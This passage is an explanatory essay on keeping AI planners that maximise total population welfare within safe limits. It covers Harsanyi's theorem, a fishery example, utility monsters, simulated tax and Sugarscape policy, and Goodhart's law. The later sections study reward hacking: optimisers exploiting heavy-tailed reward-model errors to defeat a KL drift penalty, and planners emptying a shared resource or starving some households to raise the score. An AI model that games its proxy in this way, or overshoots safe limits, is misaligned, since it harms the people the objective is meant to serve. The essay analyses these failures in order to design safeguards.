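# Keeping AI systems that maximise a population's total welfare within safe limits

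## What a summed population objective is, and what counts as overshooting

A summed objective is a score that an AI system calculates by adding up one number for each person or agent in a population. The system then chooses the action that makes the total as large as possible. Economists and moral philosophers have compared policies by such totals since Jeremy Bentham, and AI researchers have used them in automated planning, simulated tax policy and training on user feedback. The approach is attractive because it counts everybody and settles every choice with a single number. Even when the total is the right one to maximise, though, a system that pursues it hard enough may exhaust a resource or sacrifice a few people whenever that raises the score.

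Safeguards against this come from welfare economics, population ethics, control theory and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Each safeguard limits the harm that pursuing a total can do, so "bounded-risk design" is a fair description of them, although no established school goes by that name.

### Utilities and ways of combining them

A utility function gives each state of the world a number for how good that state is for one person, or how strongly that person prefers it. A social welfare function is any rule that turns everyone's utilities into a single number. One such rule is the plain sum, which for n people is W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The average divides that sum by n. The minimum, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off person's utility. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, discuss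 both the sum and the minimum as goals for AI systems. They note that if each person's utility rises in strict proportion to what that person consumes, the sum reduces to total consumption, and it no longer matters who gets what.

Adding utilities presupposes that someone can measure them and compare them between people. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this requires a specific kind of comparison. Maximising the sum requires comparable differences, so a gain of one unit must mean the same for Ann as for Bob, but it does not matter where each person's zero lies. Maximising the minimum requires comparable levels, because somebody has to identify who is worst off. Suppose action A gives Ann 4 and Bob 1, while action B gives each of them 2. The choice between A and B then depends on the scale used for Bob's utilities.

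| Bob's scale | Sum, A | Sum, B | Minimum, A | Minimum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Every number multiplied by 10 | 14 | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 added to every number | 15 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

Multiplying Bob's numbers by ten reverses the ranking by sum, although nothing about Bob has changed. Adding ten to them instead does not change the ranking by sum, but it reverses the ranking by minimum. Ranking by average gives the same order as ranking by sum here, as it does whenever the actions leave the number of people unchanged.

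People have long disagreed about whether anyone can know the right scale for comparing different people's welfare. The economist Lionel Robbins influentially argued that such comparisons are meaningless. Harsanyi thought that economists and philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary goods and misfortunes, but he conceded it for things like the enjoyment of very esoteric art. His view is fairly reassuring for a system that distributes fish or money, but less so for one that scores conversations.

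### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The main argument for adding utilities, rather than multiplying them or taking the minimum, is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He granted that the naive idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not withstood its critics, and instead derived the sum from premises about risk.

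Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out those premises with very little mathematics. The first two are that each individual's evaluation of risky prospects and the moral evaluation of them both follow expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The third, the ex-ante Pareto principle, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Together they imply that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b in the notation of Mongin (1994). Equal weights require one more premise, that it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being.

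The proof sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 on their own scale. On the moral scale, 0 is both people having their worst outcome and 1 is both having their best. Suppose Ann rates some outcome at a, Bob rates it at s, and its moral value is an unknown x. We can find x by comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both people that outcome and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann an outcome she rates at a and Bob his worst, while tails gives Bob an outcome he rates at s and Ann her worst. Each person faces the same odds in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. The first is worth x/2. The second is worth aw/2 + sv/2, where w is the moral value of Ann having her best and Bob his worst, and v is the value of the reverse. So x = aw + sv, which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's ratings.

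Some critics object to the Pareto step. It treats a gamble in which everyone does well or everyone does badly as exactly as good as one that is certain to leave someone badly off. Some philosophers accept the principle when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky. The step is also uncomfortable for a planner in charge of a shared resource, because it treats a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone loses everything at once as no worse than a separate one-in-a-hundred chance for each person.

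Amartya Sen's objection, the best-known one, accepts the premises but disputes what they prove. The utilities in the theorem represent evaluations of gambles, and nothing so far ties them to amounts of well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, against about 3.2 when one has 10 units and the other has none, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. This rule is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, and the theorem permits it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Harsanyi established only a link between risk and inequality. Anyone who is neutral about gambles in well-being must also be neutral about how well-being is spread, and anyone averse to such gambles must favour an equal spread. Utilitarianism requires neutrality, which would make a double-or-nothing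 bet on one's entire well-being as good as declining it. The philosopher John Broome, who has done much to popularise Harsanyi's work, finds that implausible at first sight.

The dispute remains open. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on the ground that well-being has no precise quantity of its own, so theorists are free to use utility to define one. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, had earlier formalised Sen's objection. He conceded that one reply correctly identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it gave Harsanyi's reading the normative support it needs. Mongin considers at least one of Sen's major objections answered. Mongin and Pivato (2018) give more weight to the problem that the theorem does not extend well to Leonard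 Savage's version of decision theory, in which probabilities are each person's own beliefs rather than given odds. This problem bears directly on machine planners, because their probabilities are estimates that the people affected may not share.

So there is a good argument for adding up some quantity across a population, a weaker one for adding up well-being itself, and a still weaker one for adding up income or tonnes of fish.

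### Where AI systems have such objectives

The simplest case is a planner for a whole society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define one whose reward is the aggregated utility of the society's members. *Social Environment Design (SED)*, a 2024 talk on AI-led policymaking, describes simulated citizens who vote on the aggregation rule, choosing from a family that includes the ordinary average and, at one extreme, the minimum.

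Policy simulators are closer to something one can run. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates income tax. A hundred workers, each a language model with a persona and a skill level drawn from US census data, choose how many hours to work. Another language model, the planner, sets marginal rates in seven brackets once per "tax year" of 128 steps. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner maximises the sum, over all workers and all steps, of utility divided by pre-tax income. A unit of utility for someone who earns $20,000 therefore counts ten times as much as a unit for someone who earns $200,000. With 128-step tax years, the planner reached about 90% of the best score attainable in the simulation.

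Products trained on user feedback are a less obvious case, because nobody writes the sum down. Developers show people pairs of answers, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the chatbot to score well on that model. ChatGPT, for example, collects ratings from its users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that when the labels are pooled from an unrepresentative group, the result optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

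*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the average utility of all users as the proper target, citing Harsanyi as justification, and shows that the usual method of fitting a reward model to users' choices can miss it. In the paper's example, 70% of users mildly favour an answer, at utility 1, and 30% dislike it, at utility −M. With M at 10 the average is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, yet the reward model gives the answer a positive score, and does so however large M is. This happens because choices reveal little about how strongly a user dislikes an answer once the user is almost certain to reject it. A chatbot trained in the usual way therefore maximises something like a weighted total of users' utilities, with weights that no one chose. In a simulation with digital twins of real users, the usual method disagreed with the population's average preference in 12% of comparisons, against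 8% for the paper's proposed estimator.

### One planner or many maximisers

A single system that maximises a total is easy to confuse with many agents that each maximise their own share. The tax simulator contains both, since each worker pursues only its own utility while the planner pursues the weighted sum. The GovSim fishery in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains only separate maximisers. Five language-model agents share a lake, and each receives a reward equal to its own catch. If they empty the lake, the explanation is the tragedy of the commons. A fisher who takes an extra tonne keeps all of it but bears only a fraction of the loss. The rest of the loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on others and the fisher doesn't take it into account. Externalities are central to Korinek and Balwit's distinction between an AI system aligned with its operator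 and one aligned with society.

A planner that maximises the total catch already counts every household's losses, because each lost tonne lowers its score. If it still empties the lake, the cause must be how it weighs the present against the future, errors in its model of the lake, or a mismatch between tonnes caught and welfare. Piatti and colleagues found communication critical to cooperation among separate fishers, but that remedy doesn't apply to a lone planner, which has nobody to negotiate with.

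### The lake, and what counts as overshooting

GovSim's lake makes a convenient test case for safeguards once a single planner takes over from the five fishers (the planner is an addition; Piatti and colleagues have none). Five households live off a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish and starts full. Each month the planner sets a catch for every household. Whatever remains in the water then doubles before the next month, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the stock collapses for good. With S for the stock at the start of a month and C for the total catch:

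S(t+1) = min(100, 2 × (S(t) − C(t))) if S(t) − C(t) ≥ 5, and 0 otherwise.

If the households catch 50 tonnes from a full lake, or 10 each, the remaining 50 double to 100 by the next month, so they can catch 50 every month indefinitely. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 double to 80. If they catch 96, only 4 tonnes remain and the fishery ends.

The planner maximises the discounted sum of catches, C(0) + γC(1) + γ²C(2) + …, over an unlimited number of months. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies welfare once for each month of delay. At γ = 0.99, a tonne caught a year from now counts as about 0.89 of a tonne today; at γ = 0.9, it counts as 0.28. Utility here is tonnes caught, Korinek and Balwit's special case, so giving 10 tonnes to each of the five households scores the same as giving all 50 to one. The planner also relies on a world model, its estimate of the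 probability of each result of an action. For the lake, this covers estimates of the fish stock's size and regrowth rate, either of which may be wrong.

The safe region is the set of states that the designers regard as acceptable. For the lake, a minimal version requires at least 5 tonnes of fish to remain after every catch. A cautious designer would set the limit well above 5 tonnes and might add a minimum amount of fish for each household. Overshoot means pushing the world out of the safe region because doing so raises the objective, or seems to. A faulty world model is enough to cause this. If a planner estimates the stock at 100 tonnes when it is only 80, and orders a catch of 76, 4 tonnes will remain instead of the predicted 24.

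A degenerate outcome scores very highly on the objective, although almost nobody would accept it as good. For example, if one household receives all 50 tonnes every month while the other four starve, the lake's stock stays healthy and the planner's score is as high as under an equal division. This outcome falls outside the safe region only if the designers included a household minimum in the region's definition.

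Designers can safeguard such a planner in three ways. They can change the objective, for instance by counting a household's tenth tonne for less than its first. They can keep the objective but restrict the permitted actions, for instance by forbidding any catch that would leave fewer than 20 tonnes in the water. Karten and colleagues similarly limit each change in a tax bracket to 20 percent. Designers can also weaken the optimisation, so that the planner accepts a plan that is good enough, or picks at random among several good ones, instead of searching for the highest-scoring one.

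## Why the best total often lies at the edge of what is safe

Suppose the planner measures total welfare perfectly, so that a tonne of fish adds one unit of welfare to whichever household receives it and nothing else matters. The planner may still empty the lake, fish it so hard that a small mistake empties it, or feed one household while the others starve, because doing so can produce the highest total. The next section covers errors in measuring welfare.

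### What a tonne left in the water is worth

The planner can catch a tonne now, which adds 1 to the total, or leave it in the lake, where it becomes two tonnes by next month. Catching those two then adds 2γ. If γ is below 0.5, 2γ is less than 1, so the planner gets the highest total, 100, by catching every tonne at once. Catching 50 tonnes every month for ever gives a total of 50/(1 − γ), which is about 83 at γ = 0.4.

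When γ is above 0.5, leaving fish in the lake to breed increases the total, but only up to a point. Fifty tonnes are enough to refill the lake, so leaving a fifty-first adds nothing to next month's stock. The planner therefore leaves exactly 50 tonnes and catches 50, whether γ is 0.51 or 0.99. For any resource, if using more raises the total only up to some limit, the highest total lies at that limit.

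A monthly discount factor of 0.5 is extremely impatient, but the fish in this lake also breed extremely fast. If a stock grows more slowly, a planner can score highest by emptying the lake even at an ordinary discount rate. For a stock that multiplies by r each period, the threshold is γ = 1/r, so if the stock can grow by at most 5% a year, the threshold is about 0.95. A planner that discounts the future at 6% a year, an ordinary rate in commercial investment, would then score highest by fishing out the stock immediately, assuming that fish cost nothing to catch and keep their value when they all arrive at once.

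Fisheries scientists know the lake's growth rule, multiplication up to a hard limit, as the Hockey-Stick model. Cattoni, South and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets*, compare it with the more widely used Beverton-Holt model, in which growth slows gradually as the population nears its limit k, so that x fish become f(x) = rx / (1 + (r − 1)x/k). For smooth curves like this one they use a rule proved by Reed: leave s fish in the water, where f′(s) = 1/γ. At that point the last fish left behind adds just enough to the next period's stock to make up for the delay. For the Beverton-Holt curve the solution is

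s = k(√(rγ) − 1)/(r − 1).

With r = 2 and k = 100, a planner that does not discount leaves a reserve of 41 tonnes. The reserve shrinks as the planner becomes less patient, to 34 tonnes at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 0.6 and zero at γ = 0.5.

### A quota with no margin

A patient planner can also empty the lake if its world model is slightly wrong. Suppose its model predicts that the fish double every month, but they multiply by 1.8. The planner sets a fixed quota of 50 tonnes a month. The stock at the start of each month is 100, 90, 72 and then 39.6 tonnes, and the fourth month's catch empties the lake. A quota of 44.4 tonnes would have lasted forever, because the 55.6 tonnes left behind would grow back to 100 each month.

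| Catch in tonnes, if growth is 1.8 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 39.6 | 0 |
| Fixed quota of 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Leave 50 in the water | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Even with an accurate growth rate, the quota would leave no room for bad luck. Suppose the fish really do double, but a disease kills 10 of the 100 tonnes in a full lake. With a quota of 40 tonnes, the stock is back at 100 the next month. With a quota of 44, recovery takes three months. At 45 the stock stays at 90 indefinitely, and at 50 it falls to 80, 60 and 20 in successive months, then disappears.

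Real stocks behave in a similar way. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* summarises work by Beddington and May, who analysed simple models with a stable equilibrium. They noted that a disturbed stock takes longer to recover as fishing approaches the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can supply indefinitely. The article also cites a study by Mullon and colleagues of 1,519 records of fish landings over 50 years, which included 366 collapses. In one of the three patterns they found, landings dropped suddenly to zero after years of apparent stability. A planner that judged the lake by its catches would see the same pattern. In the example with growth of 1.8, catches are exactly on target for the first three months.

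The usual remedy is to leave a fixed amount of fish in the water and let the catch vary. Cattoni and colleagues report that, across a wide range of models with random fluctuations, this gives a better sustainable yield than fixing the catch. It also works well in the lake example. If growth is 1.8 and the planner always leaves 50 tonnes, it catches 40 a month from the second month on, which is 90% of the best sustainable catch. It can even overestimate the stock by 10 tonnes every month without disaster. If the fish really double, it leaves 40 tonnes each time and settles at a catch of 40. So the collapse in the example comes from combining the maximum with a fixed quota. A planner that counts the fish every month and corrects itself can pursue the total much more safely, if someone can count the resource often enough and one bad month does no permanent damage.

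Knowing the right amount to leave is harder. Cattoni and colleagues fitted three growth models to data from 284 fisheries. A single model reached a probability above 95% in fewer than 5% of the datasets. The Beverton-Holt model also often fitted best on data they had simulated from a different model. Leaving too many fish loses less of the catch here than leaving too few. If the lake followed a Beverton-Holt curve with r = 2, the best amount to leave would be 41 tonnes, but leaving 50 would still give 97% of the best sustainable catch. In the lake as described, leaving 41 tonnes would give only 83%.

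Fisheries managers have partly learned this. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* explains that, under the European Union's framework, scientists treat the fishing rate that would in theory produce the maximum sustainable yield as a limit to avoid, because exceeding it puts the stock at risk.

### Known risks worth taking

The plan with the highest expected total can include a risk of collapse even when the planner knows that risk precisely, so better information would not solve the problem. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) studied this in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, using a model with a single decision-maker and an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, low pressure on the environment gives a modest, certain reward. High pressure typically gives a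 larger reward, but with probability δ the environment collapses into the degraded state, which gives no reward. Under low pressure, a degraded environment recovers with probability ρ at each step.

In the illustrations by Barfuss and colleagues, the low reward is half the high one and ρ is 0.2. If δ is 0.1 and the decision-maker does not discount, high pressure keeps the environment prosperous two thirds of the time and yields an average of (1 − δ)ρ/(ρ + δ) = 0.6 of the high reward, while low pressure yields 0.5. The best policy is therefore to cause a collapse, wait for recovery and cause another, and this remains best until δ reaches one in seven. Barfuss and colleagues found that the conflict between the optimal policy and the safe one persists without any discounting, although critics of welfare optimisation in environmental policy often blame the discount rate.

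They count a policy as safe only if it never leads to the degraded state, so high pressure is unsafe however small δ may be. They call a policy sustainable if every state it eventually visits still offers at least some minimum value. When they varied all five parameters of the model evenly between 0 and 1, the tests of optimality, sustainability and safety gave the same result in about 45% of the parameter space. Where the results differed, the most common case was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. They suggest that the climate may lie near the edge of that region, but an even spread over the parameters indicates little about how often real resources fall into it.

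Collapse in the lake is permanent (ρ = 0), which changes the result. Without discounting, even a tiny monthly risk of collapse outweighs any increase in the catch, because the risk makes eventual collapse certain and the fishery would otherwise last for ever. Discounting can make the risk worth taking again. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the sum as a 1% chance each month that everything ends. Adding a 1% monthly risk of collapse roughly halves the time over which the planner expects to collect anything, and doubling the catch makes up for that. So a planner with γ = 0.99 that can double its catch will accept a permanent-collapse risk of just under 1% a month, which gives the lake about a 70% chance of collapsing within ten years.

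### One household takes everything

So far the total has not depended on who receives the fish, so starving four households to feed one only tied with equal shares. Now suppose that one household gets 3 units of welfare from each tonne, while each of the other four gets 1. A tonne always adds most in that one household, so the planner sends all 50 tonnes there and scores 150. Equal shares of 10 tonnes would score 30 + 40 = 70, less than half as much.

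This is a small version of the utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The monster gains more from each sacrifice than others lose by making it, so a utilitarian would have to let it consume everyone. Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine such a life, which weakens the example. His reply has some force against a creature whose welfare outweighs that of billions of people, but little against the lake example, where the household only needs to benefit three times as much as its neighbours.

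In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to adding up welfare across people. One person can sensibly accept a hard month for a better year, because the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Utilitarianism, he argued, extends this reasoning to a whole society and so ignores the separateness of persons. The household that eats 50 tonnes does nothing to compensate the four that go without. His objection also applies to the discounted sum over time, because some of the people who will depend on the lake in 25 years are not yet born. At γ = 0.99 per month, a tonne for them counts as about 0.05 of a tonne today.

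Harsanyi argues for the sum without treating society as one large person. A risk-neutral person with an equal chance of belonging to each household would prefer the unequal lake, because a one-in-five chance of 150 units is worth 30 on average, while an equal division is worth 14. Whether this answers Rawls depends on how far that choice should bind people who already know which household they belong to. The four hungry households never took the gamble, and I see no reason why they should feel bound by it.

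The more practical utilitarian reply is that goods have diminishing marginal utility: a household's fortieth tonne does less for it than its first. If all five households have the same utility function and it flattens out in this way, the sum is highest when they share equally. Economists have long used this argument to defend redistribution. (A designer can also build such a curve into the objective deliberately, which is a safeguard with a section of its own.)

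The reply weakens once households differ. If welfare is the square root of the tonnes received, and three times the square root in the favoured household, the best division gives that household 34.6 tonnes and each of the others 3.8. This is better than nothing, but it may still be less than they need to live. Amartya Sen described the most troubling case in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). If a disability halves the welfare a person gets from any given income, maximising total welfare gives that person less income than others, although he or she is already worse off. With square-root utilities, a person without the disability would get four times as much.

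Diminishing utility also fails to protect people who need a minimum amount of a good before it helps them. Suppose a storm leaves only 30 tonnes for the month, to be divided among five households that each need 10 to survive. Equal shares of 6 tonnes would save nobody, so the total is highest when three households get 10 tonnes each and two get nothing. Many people would accept that choice in an emergency, but it shows that diminishing utility protects people only once they have enough for the utility curve to begin flattening.

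### Putting everyone on the same scale

The favoured household dominates because its utilities are on a larger scale, so an obvious fix is to rescale everyone's utilities before adding them. One method gives each person's utilities the same variance across the available options, so that nobody gains influence merely by having larger numbers.

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that an AI system built on such a sum would give disproportionate influence to someone with a very "spiky" utility function, who cares intensely about a few options and regards all the others as equally bad. He assumes that the system knows everyone's utilities perfectly, so the problem does not come from lying or poor measurement.

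Suppose a person likes a share p of the options equally and dislikes the rest equally. Before rescaling, the gap between a liked and a disliked option is 1 and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Setting the variance to 1 increases the gap to 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Share of options the person likes | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 |
| 0.01% | 100 |

Suppose the five households must choose among 100 fishing plans. Four of them each like half the plans, and the fifth likes only one, which the other four all dislike. Together, the four can give any other plan at most 4 × 2 = 8 units of support. The fifth gives its own plan 10.1 units, so that plan wins.

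Cederborg's example has the same structure on a much larger scale. Bob wants one successor AI and gives every other option the lowest possible utility. Billions of ordinary people each consider a great many options nearly ideal and a great many nearly the worst. With n options, Bob's gap is about √n. If each of 8 billion other people has a gap of 2, Bob outvotes them all once n exceeds roughly 2.6 × 10²⁰, even if they all consider his choice the worst possible outcome. A powerful system choosing how to design its successor, or how to arrange the world, would have far more options than that.

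The example depends on counting every option equally and on someone being as single-minded as Bob. A system that considered only a few dozen plans would give him little extra power over a large population. Cederborg observes that the problem does not arise when one person uses the same method to weigh moral theories, partly because that person considers far fewer actions. But in the table, influence grows gradually with pickiness, so even with equal variance, a milder Bob would still count for more than his neighbours.

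### Average welfare and survival in a simulated society

Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, describe a simulation in which higher welfare does not always go with higher survival. They adapted Sugarscape, a model that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced in the 1990s. Two hundred agents move about a grid, trade with one another and harvest two foods that grow back, called sugar and spice. Each agent has its own range of vision and rate of consumption, and dies if it runs out of either food. Munson and colleagues made sugar a dirty good, meaning that harvesting or eating it pollutes the cell where this happens. The pollution lowers the agents' welfare and influences where they move.

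The policymaker controls a pollution cap, a tax on trading sugar and a tax on eating it. The cap forbids harvesting sugar on any cell where pollution exceeds a threshold, and an agent whose harvest is stopped receives a fixed amount of spice. Agents also get the tax on eating sugar back as spice. Munson and colleagues ran an optimisation algorithm three times, once to maximise average welfare, once to maximise the share of agents still alive at the end, and once to minimise inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same welfare. For each objective, the algorithm tried 105 combinations of settings, averaging over repeated runs of 500 steps.

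| Objective | Pollution cap | Trade tax | Consumption tax | Average welfare | Survival | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 9.13 | 0% | 83% | 93.22 | 8% | 0.32 |
| Survival | 13.27 | 10% | 0% | 49.10 | 13% | 0.39 |
| Equality | 6 | 0% | 30% | 31.53 | 1% | 0.16 |

Welfare is nearly twice as high under the policy that maximises it as under the policy that maximises survival (93.22 compared with 49.10), but survival is 8% instead of 13%, or about 16 agents instead of 26. Both policies are optimised, so these figures do not show the effect of intervening in an unregulated society. A likely reason for the extra deaths is that the welfare policy restricts and taxes sugar more heavily, and every agent needs sugar to live. Munson and colleagues had noticed in earlier runs that setting the cap much below 6 usually killed everyone.

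Welfare here is an average, which can rise simply because badly off agents die, and changes in the number of people raise further problems for any total or average. In this case, though, the welfare policy also has the higher total, so a planner choosing between these two policies by total welfare would pick it even though it leaves fewer agents alive. If the average covers only survivors, its 16 agents at 93.22 have a total of about 1,490, against about 1,280 for the other policy's 26 agents at 49.10. If the average covers all 200 agents, the welfare policy's lead is even larger.

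The equality policy did worse than either. It produced a very equal society but left only about two agents alive. So any single number, not just a sum, can reach its best value while something it leaves out gets much worse.

The simulation is weak evidence about real policies. Its agents follow a few fixed rules, and most of them die under every policy tested, perhaps because the available instruments do little to keep them alive. When Munson and colleagues optimised the trade tax alone, the conflict was smaller. Survival was about 11% under the welfare objective and 14% under the survival objective, and average welfare was about 56 and 48 respectively. They set no lower limit on survival, and suggest that future work add constraints or optimise several objectives together.

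The sensitivity tests bear on the earlier problem of faulty world models. The best policy for each of the three objectives depended on how much pollution sugar caused and how much food the hungriest agents needed. For welfare, it also depended on the smallest stock of food an agent could start with. A real policymaker would have to estimate all of these, and a policy based on wrong estimates could miss even the objective it was designed for.

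## When the measured total is only a stand-in for welfare

A planner cannot observe welfare directly, so it maximises a measurable proxy, such as tonnes of fish landed, survey answers or ratings, which its designers expect to rise and fall with welfare. Goodhart's law is the warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a 1975 remark about monetary economics by Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. Part of the law follows from picking the highest score out of many, so it applies even when nobody cheats and the measure is well chosen.

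### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the planner compares 1,000 fishing plans. Each plan's measured total is its true total plus an error, and the errors average zero over all the plans. The plan with the highest measured total probably came first for two reasons: it is better than most, and its error happened to be favourable. Its true total is therefore probably lower than its measured one, although the measurement of a plan picked at random would be right on average. (Errors in the world model bias the choice in the same way.)

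If the true totals have variance a, the measurement errors have variance b, and both are normal and independent of each other, then on average a/(a + b) of the top-scoring plan's measured lead over the typical plan is real. If the two variances are equal, half the lead is real. The planner should still choose the top-scoring plan, because no other plan has a higher expected total, but it should expect only half the measured improvement. A planner that treats the whole lead as real will accept a risk of collapse for a gain that is, on average, half as large as it expects.

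Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to errors that are correlated with true welfare. If c is the covariance between the error and true welfare, the real share becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They prove their result for cases where true totals vary more than the errors do, and in those cases the share stays positive. If the errors vary more and tend to be higher for worse plans, the share can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so true welfare falls by a quarter of a unit for each further unit of measured welfare.

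### Errors that people share

When a planner adds up many people's welfare, errors that are independent between people mostly cancel, but errors they share do not. Suppose the planner measures the welfare of 10,000 people under each plan, and each person's figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. In the average over all 10,000 people, the standard deviation of this error falls to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If the figures also contain an error that is the same for everyone under a given plan, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it stays at 0.1 in the average however many people the planner measures.

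Suppose also that the 1,000 plans are equally good, and that the errors are normally distributed and independent across plans. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score is therefore expected to exceed the plan's true average welfare by about 0.03 if there are only personal errors, and by about 0.32 if there is only the shared error, even though the shared error is a tenth as large as the personal error for any one person.

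| People measured | Overestimate from personal errors | From the shared error | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A bigger search slightly increases the overestimate caused by the shared error, from 0.32 with 1,000 plans to 0.49 with a million.

When the plans are equally good, the shared error makes the chosen plan look better than it is, but the choice loses no welfare. If the plans' true averages vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shared error also lowers the welfare achieved. The winning plan beats the typical plan by about 0.32 when there are only personal errors, almost exactly as measured. When there is only the shared error, its real lead is 0.23, half the measured lead of 0.46.

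The damage comes from errors that people share but that differ between plans. A scale that reads 10% too heavy for every household under every plan doesn't change the ranking. But if the planner asks households how satisfied they are, and everyone feels well off in a month with a large catch regardless of how it affects next year's stock, all five answers err in the same direction for the same plans. Asking 10,000 households would only make the planner more confident, because the standard error calculated from the spread of their answers would be about 0.01, a thirtieth of the actual overestimate.

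### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are hardly ever enormous, but errors with a heavy tail sometimes are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does when the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Averaging then protects the planner less than the standard deviation suggests. With 10,000 people and errors of that kind, the average is too high by 1 or more in roughly one plan in a hundred million, nearly always because a single person's figure is too high by about 10,000. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, an average that was too high by 1 would be a hundred standard deviations from the true value, which would practically never happen. A planner that searches a few hundred million plans will probably find some with these extreme errors, and it will choose one of them.

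El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form applies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for selection. Suppose a system picks at random among options whose score exceeds some threshold, and the errors are independent of welfare. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than welfare does, raising the threshold eventually brings expected welfare back to that of an option picked at random from all of them. If the errors have a very light tail, as normally distributed errors do, and welfare has no upper limit, expected welfare keeps rising with the threshold.

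This matters for a safeguard that developers already use. When they train a chatbot to score well on a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, which is how the chatbot behaved before this stage of training. The system maximises

average score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far apart two policies are. For each possible output, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes it, then averages over the new policy's outputs. The idea is to stay close to familiar behaviour, where the reward model is reliable.

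Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty for diverging from the reference policy ineffective. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's outputs exceed x with probability 1/x³. A new policy copies the reference, except that 1% of the time it produces an output that scores above 1,000. This raises the average score by more than 10, at a divergence of about 0.15. If the policy instead produces an output that scores above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by more than 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.0003. Producing even higher scores even more rarely can bring the penalty as close to zero as one likes while keeping the same rise. If the high scores are errors, users are no better off than under the reference policy. With normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1, a rise of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

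So a drift penalty limits the damage only if extreme errors are rare enough, and a designer seldom knows whether they are. Kwa and colleagues note that the policies in their proof are only one family among many high-scoring ones, and that training may not find them. They also examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.

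Light tails are not enough, because the guarantee also assumes that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but is noisy about mediocre ones. Its errors are normally distributed with mean zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all the highest scores go to mediocre answers, because a large error on a mediocre answer is much more likely than an extraordinary answer. They suspect that a similar link between error and quality explains why earlier experiments found that quality fell as systems optimised a reward model harder.

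Capping the score rules out abnormally high values, but it also makes the system ignore real gains and losses above the cap. A designer can also make the system search less hard for the highest score, as quantilisers and soft maximisation do.

### When the proxy leaves something out

An omission is worse than a random error, because a planner can raise the score by using up whatever the score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this must eventually reduce welfare.

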